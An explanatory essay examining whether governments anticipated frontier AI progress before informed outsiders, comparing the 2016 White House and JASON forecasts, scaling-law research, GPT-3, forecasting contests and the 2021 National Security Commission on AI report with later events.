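# Did governments foresee frontier AI advances before the public did?

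## What it means for a government to know first

Some people believe that governments knew before everyone else what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would do, either through secret research or through private dealings with the companies that build it. The best-known expression of this belief is a New York Times headline from 4 March 2025, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". It introduced a podcast interview by the columnist Ezra Klein with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system able to do almost any cognitive task that a human can. Other writers have since cited the headline. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, for example, cites it while arguing that Washington has acted as "chief enabler" of American AI companies.

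Whether the headline is true is hard to settle, partly because officials can know that AGI is coming only if it is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero, a forecast that nobody can score before 2027 or 2028. He attributed officials' confidence to AI companies, which profit when people think AGI is near and have convinced many people in government who lack technical training. If he is right, the officials got their belief from industry rather than from inside knowledge.

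Readers of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI, disputed the headline *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* in a thread of the same name. One argued that a government that truly expected AGI would ban the companies or take them over, and that since Washington had done neither, it plainly "hasn't a clue". But officials can expect AGI and still lack the legal power to act, or disagree about what to do, so their inaction is weak evidence of ignorance. Expensive action is better evidence of belief, though it doesn't show exactly what the officials believed.

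### Language models, compute and the frontier

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3 and the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT are examples. A large language model uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction.

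*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower data, and with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Because the model learns its abilities this way, instead of having engineers write them in by hand as they would with ordinary software, developers have to test it to find out what it can do. Even they may be unsure of its abilities until late in the process.

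Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The word "compute" can also mean the chips themselves, or their speed per second, so a calculation with made-up round numbers may help. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the training compute comes to

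10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Compute matters to governments because it depends on things a state can count and obstruct, such as chips, buildings and electricity. It is also useful to forecasters, since researchers have found in measurements that a model's prediction error falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. These patterns are called scaling laws.

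Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A program that only plays chess doesn't count because it isn't general-purpose. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is now far behind the leading models. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few organisations can do it, and they see their own models before anyone else does.

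### Public, company-private and classified knowledge

Public knowledge includes published papers, released models, company announcements, and government reports and budgets. Anyone with time and some training can use it. Much of what officials have said about AI is based on this material, and an official who reads it carefully has no advantage over a graduate student who does the same.

Company-private knowledge is what a developer knows about its own unreleased models. A company can use a model internally for months before it sells access to anyone. In the meantime it decides whom to tell, and sometimes it tells everyone. In 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased, experimental model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, though the public had no way to use the model.

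Governments sometimes learn of an advance early because a company tells them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a testing body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. This gives officials more than a few weeks of lead time, because they can see abilities that ordinary users will not encounter even after release.

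Classified knowledge is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance, so outsiders can check very little of it. Defense One (2026) reported in August that Kosiba, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber operations for the United States, spoke of many conversations with frontier AI companies. Kosiba did not disclose which models the agency uses or whether it has ever had an unreleased one. Even "access" to a model is ambiguous, since the NSA could use it through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government system, or borrow it to test the security of classified networks.

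Knowledge can be both private to a company and classified. If a developer shows an unreleased model to an intelligence analyst who then writes a secret memo about it, the memo is classified, but the company made the discovery. The analyst learned of the model before the public but after the developer's staff. The popular belief, in its strong form, claims much more than this, because it requires the state to have discovered something through its own secret work. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* takes the more modest version for granted. It says that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and that early testing mainly gives Washington a head start on what is coming.

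### Capability, date, uptake and consequences

"They saw it coming" can refer to at least four different things, and a forecaster can get one right and miss the rest.

- **Capability** is what a model will be able to do, for instance write working computer code.
- **Date** is when it will be able to do it.
- **Uptake** is how many people will use it, and how soon.
- **Consequences** are what follows for jobs, crime, war or politics.

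It is easy to predict a capability without saying when it will arrive. Computer scientists have expected machines to converse fluently for many decades, but that alone doesn't earn any of them credit for foreseeing a particular chatbot. Predicting dates remains difficult even for people who follow the subject full time. In a report commissioned by governments, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for the years to 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. Such a wide range is some evidence against the idea that officials privately know the timetable.

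How widely people use AI depends as much on price, design and habit as on the model. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did. More than half the population used it in some countries, but the share probably stayed below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Laboratory tests of the models would have revealed little about that pattern. Tests also tend to overstate how useful a model will be in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work.

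Consequences are even harder to foresee, including for those with privileged access. In 2025 several developers tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They added safeguards and released the models. These companies had full access to their models and internal records, and they still could not predict the consequences of release. A government official with a few weeks of access is unlikely to do better.

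### A test for anticipation

A fair test of whether a government anticipated an advance has two conditions. A dated record must show that the government held a specific expectation or took an action that required substantial resources, and an informed outsider must have been unable to reach the same view on the same day from published work. An informed outsider is someone who follows the published research closely but has no security clearance and no job at an AI developer.

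A government's expectation needs a dated record, because after an event people sincerely recall having expected it, and former officials have reasons to say so in public. The expectation must also be specific enough that it could have proved wrong. "AI will transform national security" is too vague, since almost no course of events would refute it, whereas "within three years a program will pass the bar examination" names an ability and a deadline. An action can stand in for a written forecast if it requires a government to spend money, anger allies or give up trade, because governments do not do these things lightly. But an action can have several motives. A ministry that buys chips may expect a breakthrough or may simply want what its rival has, and the only way to tell which is to read the documents behind the purchase.

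Whether a government knew first depends mostly on what people outside it knew at the time. Suppose an official in a trade ministry reads three published papers in March and writes a memo predicting that a computer program will draft passable legal contracts within two years. Twenty months later a company releases such a program, newspapers report it as a surprise, and the memo becomes public. The official was twenty months ahead of the public. But a graduate student had read the same papers and posted the same prediction on a blog in January, so the official was early and well read but had no special knowledge.

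The verdict would change if the memo had rested on a private demonstration at the company's office and the published papers had contained no hint of what the program could do. The official would then have known before informed outsiders, so the government would pass the test, even though the company's engineers would have known before both.

Whether outsiders "could not have reached" a view is hard to judge, because it is a question about what might have happened. If an outsider published the same view by that date, the second condition plainly fails. If nobody did, the answer depends on whether the necessary information had been published and whether the conclusion was a short step from it. Reasonable people will sometimes disagree about this.

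A large state produces thousands of documents a year, and a few will match later events by chance. A correct forecast is therefore stronger evidence of foresight when the same office did not also issue many wrong ones.

Secrecy creates a bias in the opposite direction, since evidence of real foresight may be in files that outsiders can't open. Unclassified work can also be hidden. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give the US government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published that September, reported that the framework for those reviews was confidential, and that neither side had to publish the results or say whether a company took part. If the open record shows no foresight, we can safely conclude only that nobody has produced evidence of it. This doesn't prove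 that governments were ignorant, but it doesn't support the popular belief either.

The March 2025 headline does poorly on this test whether or not AGI arrives. Marcus listed people who were then calling AGI imminent, including the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic as well as columnists and podcasters. Any newspaper reader could have formed the same expectation. Showing that officials formed it first would require records from well before the interview.

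### Which part of the government

The word "government" in the headline is also imprecise. One commenter in the LessWrong thread called the state "too large, diffuse, and incoherent" to know or not know anything complicated, and was sure that some teams inside it understood AI while others would not know where to start. Another replied that a government does know something once it gives it its full attention. The first commenter answered that governments have often given a problem their full attention, missed the point, and then left the mistake in place for decades.

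The way the US organises testing supports the sceptic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a task force with experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA, and the National Institutes of Health. Officials would have little need for a task force if these bodies already shared what they knew. Defense One described months of internal deliberation in 2026 about what part the NSA should play in AI at all.

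*Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, a piece on the interview in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, portrays Buchanan as trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the arrival of such systems seriously. This suggests that his colleagues did not already share his view. Marcus, however, thought the idea had considerable influence at high levels of government. He pointed to Elon Musk's influence in the new administration and to the research centres that the British and American governments had set up, in his reading, largely on the premise that AGI was near. Both accounts can be accurate if the view was common among AI advisers but rare in the departments around them.

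A government's views can also change when a new administration takes office. As one LessWrong commenter noted, the interview described the thinking of an administration that had already left office, and its successor was deliberately breaking with it. So the author of a record matters as much as its date. A memo is evidence about the office that wrote it. A budget or a binding rule is better evidence about the government as a whole, because many departments must accept it and a minister or president must sign it, although some of the people who approved it may have had quite different reasons.

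## Forecasts by officials and outsiders from 2016 to mid-2022

In 2016 the White House and the Pentagon each wanted to know how far AI had come and whether AGI was close. The two resulting studies both concluded that AGI was a long way off. They are public, dated, and specific enough to compare with what researchers outside government thought at the time.

### The White House report and the JASON study

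The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. In the main text, the council's technology committee agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The officials had thus openly taken their forecast from people outside government.

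The officials gathered their other evidence in public too. The White House held five public workshops and published the 161 written comments it received. The council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the covering letter, which called it very unlikely by 2036, unless nearly all of the chance falls in the last four years. The officials had sided with the more cautious researchers, and they pointed to the field's history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The officials also cited a review of technology forecasts which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

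The council concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified. This argument is reasonable if such machines are decades away, but it gets weaker the sooner they arrive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very capable AI, called the White House report "very promising" because the council had acknowledged those risks and recommended research on them (*White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016). In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a line comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He wrote that the officials were very smart, and he suspected that they knew the comparison was an understatement and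 used it to avoid alarming the public.

The council's own recommendations count against Hibbard's suspicion, an early form of the belief that the government knows more than it admits. The CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence all had seats on the subcommittee that wrote the report, yet the subcommittee asked industry to tell the government when AI milestones were likely to arrive soon. It also warned that progress would become harder to monitor if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. Even the intelligence programme that the council cited as a model for forecasting technology analysed the language of patents and scientific papers. These details suggest that the government learned about AI from published work and from industry. No document has surfaced showing that any of these agencies secretly held a different view.

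The most useful pages of the report deal with warning signs. The authors had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was approaching, and the researchers gave three kinds of answer:

- a single system handles broader and less structured tasks, such as all the ordinary cleaning of a house;
- one method replaces several that used to be separate;
- a model applies what it learned on one task to others, for instance by learning to translate English into Spanish and then quickly learning to write poetry in Russian.

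Within four years a public model would make substantial progress on the last two. The officials did not expect this in 2016. A footnote explained that each application of AI seemed to need its own methods, which had made it infeasible to turn any single narrow solution into a general one.

The Pentagon's study was *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017) by JASON, a group of independent scientists, many with security clearances, who advise the US government on technical questions. The Pentagon's research office asked whether the field had made the breakthroughs that general intelligence would require, and JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." The group saw a revolution in AI but no sign of one in AGI, and recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest".

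Every briefing that JASON received for this study was unclassified, and most came from academics, even though this was the official forecast of the time most likely to draw on secrets. Nobody briefed the group on the Pentagon's own development programmes. The speakers included Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who together wrote the standard textbook on AI, along with research managers from the armed services. An outsider could have read most of the speakers' work. The public could also read the study itself almost at once, since the Federation of American Scientists (2017) posted a summary that same month.

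Some of JASON's technical judgements have held up well, such as its observation that by then only large organisations with big datasets and many graphics processors could do cutting-edge research. This is even truer in 2026. Other judgements were poor guides to what came next. The scientists thought that neural networks depended on large sets of labelled data, meaning examples that people have tagged with the right answer, and that substitutes worked only in special cases. They expected neural networks to become one component of more complicated hybrid systems. They discussed "attention" as a way to avoid wasting computation on the empty parts of an image. Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network that uses a form of attention to relate each word in a passage to the others. Nearly every large language model since then has used the transformer and has learned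 mostly from unlabelled text.

JASON was also too optimistic about self-driving vehicles. Its summary said that policy now limited them more than technology did, although a later chapter was much more cautious about the remaining engineering.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. They expected AI to write a passable high-school essay by 2026. The government's view was therefore close to the ordinary professional view. The council's 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so nobody can score it yet, but the council's reasons for it began to look dated in 2020.

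### Scaling laws and what they predict

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models, varying the size, the amount of text and the amount of compute, and measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The loss on a single word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The researchers average this over a large amount of text that the model has not seen. A model that typically gives the right word 1 chance in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0.

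Kaplan and colleagues found that if the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more training, loss *L* falls with training compute *C* roughly as

*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>.

Suppose that a developer uses ten times as much compute. The new loss divided by the old one is

10<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.89,

which is a cut of about 11%. The model with a loss of 3.0 improves to about 2.67, and now gives the right word roughly 1 chance in 14. Another tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Halving the loss would require about a million times the original compute, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million and 20 is 1 divided by 0.05.

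These gains were small and expensive, but very regular. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured held across a more than ten-million-fold increase in the quantity they varied. A developer could therefore use a series of cheap models to estimate the loss of a very expensive one before paying for it. Anyone else who had read the paper could do the same, including the officials who later acted on scaling laws when they designed the chip export controls of October 2022.

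The law doesn't predict which skills a model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a skill that people care about may affect very little of that text. If one word in every 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a model that goes from hopeless at arithmetic to perfect might cut its loss on those words from 5 to 0. Its average loss would then fall by only 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a graph.

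Scoring methods can also make a skill seem to arrive suddenly. A three-digit answer counts as correct only if all three digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 13% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 73%. Steady improvement can therefore look like a leap in the test results, and some researchers have since argued that this explains many of the apparent leaps.

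Someone who trusted the scaling law in early 2020 could therefore predict with some confidence that larger models would be better at predicting text, and could use the law to estimate when their error would fall. Predicting whether and when those models would write working code or pass exams took further judgement, because the law didn't give dates for particular capabilities.

### GPT-3 as public evidence

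OpenAI tested the law at much larger scale a few months later. In May 2020 Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The largest was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, and took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. The loss kept falling along nearly the same line as compute increased another hundredfold.

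The more surprising result was that GPT-3 could perform tasks without further training. Engineers usually had to adjust an earlier system's weights for each task, using thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could type a few examples and a new question into the prompt, and the model would often answer correctly. With the same weights, it could translate, answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do sums. This was close to the transfer that researchers had described to the White House in 2016 as a sign to watch for.

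Arithmetic showed that skills can improve unevenly as models grow. The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and rarely solved anything harder. The largest got two-digit addition right every time and three-digit addition right about 80% of the time, a jump nobody could have predicted from the loss curve.

Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from articles by human journalists. Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It also made up facts, and its long passages tended to repeat or contradict themselves.

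"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gave the network's design, the size of each model, the compute used to train it and the mixture of training text. OpenAI did not release the weights, and it described two of the book collections in the training data only vaguely. Selected users could reach the model through a paid service from June 2020. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, which let anyone in a supported country who could pay test the model.

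The models that other groups released next show how much the paper had revealed. EleutherAI, a loose collective of volunteer researchers, released a model with 6 billion weights in June 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers a model as large as GPT-3, along with the engineers' log of what had gone wrong in training it. Researchers also kept publishing their findings. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. They showed that a smaller model trained on more data could beat GPT-3 at a wide range of tasks.

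OpenAI's staff knew what GPT-3 could do some months before the paper describing it came out in May 2020. After that, officials could learn about large language models without a clearance or special access, and the National Security Commission on AI drew on GPT-3 in its March 2021 report to Congress.

Observers disagreed about what the public evidence showed. Gary Marcus, the critic of the 2025 headline, tested GPT-3 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In August 2020 they argued in *MIT Technology Review* that it had no idea what it was talking about. They gave it short stories about everyday situations, and it continued some of them absurdly, such as by advising a thirsty person to drink a mixture that it then declared lethal. Optimists and sceptics disagreed about whether more scale would remove these failures, and the paper could not settle that.

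### The forecasting contest and the expert survey

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the results of a contest that he had commissioned from Hypermind, a forecasting company. The forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score that any AI system would have reached on four standard tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, which the system must solve without a list of possible answers. Another, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that include law and medicine. The other two tests were about images and video. A year later Steinhardt compared the forecasts with the outcome:

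| Test | Forecast for mid-2022 | Best score in mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters predicted progress on video well, were somewhat too optimistic about the altered images, and badly underestimated progress on both tests of language and reasoning. They had expected systems to pass 50% on MATH only around the middle of 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast. Their forecasts still deserve to be taken seriously, because they were forecasting for money and Steinhardt had found their numbers for MATH surprisingly high when he first saw them.

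The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. The winning score came from Minerva, a Google model trained on a large body of scientific and mathematical text, which Google announced at the very end of June 2022. The original paper on the test had reported a best score in single digits, and other scores published before Minerva were not much higher. If Google had waited a few weeks, the forecast would have looked respectable. But Minerva combined a large language model, more mathematical text, and a prompt that made the model write out its steps, and all three were public knowledge by early 2022. The forecasts were also too low on MMLU, by about ten points, even though scores on that test had no such last-minute jump.

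Their forecasts for 2025 now look far too low. By that year the leading models scored above 90% on MATH, and researchers had largely stopped using the benchmark to compare them.

The research group AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. It wrote to several thousand people who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2060. That date had moved by little more than a year since the 2016 survey, although GPT-3 and the scaling laws had been published in between.

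The survey's answers also depended heavily on wording, so the 2060 figure can't be treated as the profession's considered view. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the answers for occupations came out about a century later.

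Shorter-range evidence suggests that the expert median was too slow, although in 2026 it is too early to score a forecast for 2060. The respondents of 2016 did not expect AI to write a high-school essay until 2026, but ChatGPT was writing such essays for schoolchildren by the end of 2022. When AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from little over a year before. The change followed the release of products that rested largely on published methods.

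### Individual forecasters who did better

A few outsiders drew stronger conclusions from the same papers. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, published an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis* within weeks of the GPT-3 paper. He argued that the model's new abilities came from size alone, that nobody had found the point at which more size would stop helping, and that a few million dollars of compute was trivial next to what governments spend on large scientific projects. He also explained why better text prediction should eventually require something like understanding. A weak model improves by learning spelling and grammar. Once it has learned those, its remaining errors are where the next word depends on facts, arithmetic or what a character in a story knows, so it can improve its predictions further only by getting better at those things.

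As of 2026, the direction of this argument looks right. Developers spent far more on compute, and the models became much more capable. However, Branwen gave few dates, so his predictions are harder to score than those of Steinhardt's forecasters. He also focused mostly on pre-training, whereas much of the later progress came from post-training and from letting models reason at length before answering.

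Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at a small nonprofit called the Center on Long-Term Risk, took more chances. In August 2021, the same month as Steinhardt's contest, he posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong, a year-by-year history of the next five years. A reader can hold it against events line by line:

- For 2022 he described chatbots that people find fun to talk to but that intellectuals consider shallow. ChatGPT came out that November and met with much the same response, though it proved far more useful than he had supposed.
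- For 2023 he imagined enormous hype and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later put the cost of GPT-4, which came out that year, at more than $100 million.
- He expected programs that chain together many calls to a language model, so that the model can work through a problem in stages. This became ordinary practice.
- He thought that the largest training runs would level off at about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024. By outside estimates xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, used several times more.
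- He put expert-level play at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Meta announced a system that played at about that level in November 2022.
- He predicted that AI-driven censorship and propaganda would split the internet into separate ideological territories. Nothing that tidy has happened.
- For 2026 he foresaw the age of the AI assistant, and assistants that carry out tasks of many steps are now common products.

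His forecasts were mixed in the details but very good overall. He underestimated progress in both compute and Diplomacy, even though most of his contemporaries would have called him an extreme optimist about the pace of AI. He joined OpenAI the following year, but he wrote the piece as an outsider and cited the public literature.

Some careful forecasters fell in between. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, circulated a long draft report that used trends in compute to estimate when AI might transform the economy. Her median estimate was about 2050. She used the same kind of evidence as Kokotajlo and had thought about it for longer than almost anyone. In August 2022 she moved her estimate to about 2040, partly because language models had improved faster than she expected.

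Many people posted predictions about AI online in those years, and readers remember the ones that came true, just as they would with a government memo. Branwen and Kokotajlo may therefore simply have been lucky. Kokotajlo's piece is hard to explain as luck, because he made a connected series of claims and most of them pointed in the right direction. The case for Branwen rests more on his reasons, which he explained in enough detail for others to criticize.

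An official in 2021 could not have told from their writing alone that these two, a pseudonymous essayist and a junior researcher at a nonprofit, were the ones to believe. They disagreed with hundreds of published specialists, a paid forecasting contest, and the conclusions of the White House and JASON. Their reasoning was free to read, but acting on it would have meant setting aside the advice that a government normally relies on.

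## What the National Security Commission on AI expected in 2021

Congress had already created a panel to supply that kind of advice, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), in its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It asked the commission how the United States should develop AI for its national security. The commission began work in March 2019 and delivered its final report in March 2021, ten months after the GPT-3 paper and twenty months before ChatGPT. Its members received classified briefings, and several held senior posts at large technology companies, so they should have been as well placed as anyone in Washington to know before the public what language models would do.

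### The commissioners and what they could see

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Andrew Moore, who ran AI in Google's cloud business; and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests for the CIA and other agencies, and Jason Matheny had directed the intelligence community's research agency. Leaders of the congressional intelligence committees nominated four of the fifteen members, including Darby and Matheny, according to the commission's published list.

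Some commissioners might also have learned of AI advances early through their employers. Horvitz worked at Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Moore worked at Google, which had language models it had not released. No public document shows that either man told the commission anything about unreleased models. Both companies also sold cloud computing to the government, so they had a commercial reason to want it to adopt AI quickly.

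In a letter in NSCAI's *Final Report*, the executive director recalled "countless briefings", classified and unclassified, and thanked the agencies that lent the commission civilian and military staff. According to the report's preface, commissioners and staff took part in hundreds of discussions.

If the commission had made a forecast from secret material, it would probably have put it in a classified annex. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the commission's publications as an initial report, two interim reports, two more quarterly memoranda, some papers on COVID-19 and the final report, with no classified annex among them. In July 2020, NSCAI (2020) recommended a "classified Technology Annex", but the Pentagon was to write it as part of its own defence strategy. An unlisted annex to the commission's report could still exist, since the commission's promise of openness, according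 to the preface, did not cover classified material.

Much of the rest is public. The commission streamed about 15 hours of meetings, released more than 2,500 pages of material and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. Some of this openness was involuntary, because a privacy group had sued to make the commission obey open-records and open-meetings laws.

The commissioners also rejected the idea that the important work was secret. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) said that AI was "not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project". It said the algorithms were public, and that if the United States lost its advantages, it would not be because it was surprised. The January 2021 draft of NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) added that the government lagged behind the commercial state of the art in most kinds of AI. The commissioners' requests suggest that they weren't writing this to mislead, as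 people with clearances could. They asked for more technical staff, better data systems and closer dealings with AI companies, which would be odd if a secret government laboratory were already ahead.

### The technical forecast

The forecast is in a chapter called "Artificial Intelligence in Context", which exists as a January draft and as the final text that the commissioners approved on 1 March. The final text omits a few phrases from the draft and adds a paper by Moore to the notes, but the main sentences about language models, forecasting and the next decade of research are the same in both.

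The commissioners wrote that AI was difficult to forecast. They said few people five years earlier would have predicted systems that could write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", citing the GPT-3 paper. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, from October 2020, had already mentioned a program that wrote like a person and called AI's progress a "step function", meaning that it came in jumps.

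Yet they did not suggest that the next jump might come from making the same kind of model larger. In NSCAI's *Final Report* they expected researchers to spend the next decade mainly on other things:

- hybrid methods, which combine neural networks with hand-written rules, stored knowledge or the laws of physics;
- ways of learning from less data;
- teamwork between people and machines;
- explainable AI, whose users can see why it gave a particular answer.

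About halfway through that decade, this forecast looks like a poor guide to how the leading models improved. Most of the gains came from larger models, post-training and longer reasoning. Hybrid methods survive in that many models can now use a calculator, a search engine or a proof checker, but the main component is still a large language model. Explainability remains a research problem. The forecast about teamwork has been much more accurate, because programmers and office workers now routinely share tasks with AI systems.

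The commissioners cited GPT-3 but missed much of its importance. One footnote in their report lists the limitations of machine learning at the time, including that systems needed large amounts of labelled data and could not generalise to related problems. JASON, the Pentagon's scientific advisers, had made much the same point about labelled data in 2017. But GPT-3 had learned without labels and could switch tasks after a few examples. Two footnotes later, the commissioners cited the GPT-3 paper as evidence that machines could write well, but they did not revise their list.

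The other sources were just as public. NSCAI cited a 2020 paper on hybrid methods by Gary Marcus, who had long argued that neural networks needed to be combined with other techniques. It cited an online debate held that December for the disagreements among researchers, and the website of Cycorp, a company that had spent decades writing down everyday facts by hand, for common sense. To show that some groups were trying to build general AI, it cited a blog post ranking four companies and an Indian trade magazine's list of nine. An unclassified report couldn't have cited secret documents, so their absence proves little, but NSCAI's choice of public sources is informative. None of the notes to the draft's forecast cites the scaling-laws paper, which had been public for a year.

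The commissioners also drew on their own specialities. The notes on human-machine teaming cite work by Horvitz, who had studied the subject for years. The description of AI as a "stack" came from Moore. The stack consists of talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration, and NSCAI called talent the "most essential requirement" because people create and manage everything else. Commissioners had also stressed talent and the workforce in testimony to Congress in September 2020.

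Scaling laws make hardware look more important than this. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, says the belief that scale is the path to advanced AI is now common among policymakers. However, the commission was not clearly wrong about talent. By 2025 Meta was reportedly offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, which suggests that good people were still scarce even for a company that could buy all the chips it wanted. The commissioners did consider compute, noting in the draft that its cost was making it harder for universities and smaller companies to compete.

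In its January draft, NSCAI wrote that breakthroughs in general AI "are decades away and in no way guaranteed", though it said the United States should still study the subject. The forecast has no footnote. The draft and the final report both introduce the topic by saying that AI had so far shown narrow and deep competence that differed fundamentally from human abilities. Because the forecast comes from the draft, it is better evidence of what the commission was willing to publish for comment in January than of what all fifteen members finally agreed on.

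Even so, the draft's forecast that general AI was decades away was firmer than the commission's position in 2019, when NSCAI called the timing of AGI "widely debated" and recommended concentrating on narrow systems for the time being. The draft took this firmer view even though GPT-3 had appeared between the two documents, which might have made the commissioners less sure that general AI was far off. Some commissioners may have privately expected it sooner, but they could have concealed that by repeating the earlier line about a debate, without circulating a forecast of decades.

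### How the expectations turned out

The warnings about cyber attacks and disinformation have held up well. NSCAI wrote that adversaries would use AI as a tool of first resort, and that human defenders could not keep up without AI of their own. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model to carry out most of the steps in a campaign against about thirty organisations. The warning about disinformation is harder to assess. Fake audio, images and text became cheap to produce and common, as the commission expected, but researchers found little sign that these fakes changed any results in the 2024 elections.

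The commission was right about these threats, but it was repeating what outsiders had already published. Its sources on deepfakes and hacking included a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* and the Georgetown University study *Automating Cyber Attacks*. Its first author was Ben Buchanan, whose interview with Ezra Klein later ran under the 2025 headline. OpenAI had also publicly cited the risk of automated disinformation in February 2019, when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2.

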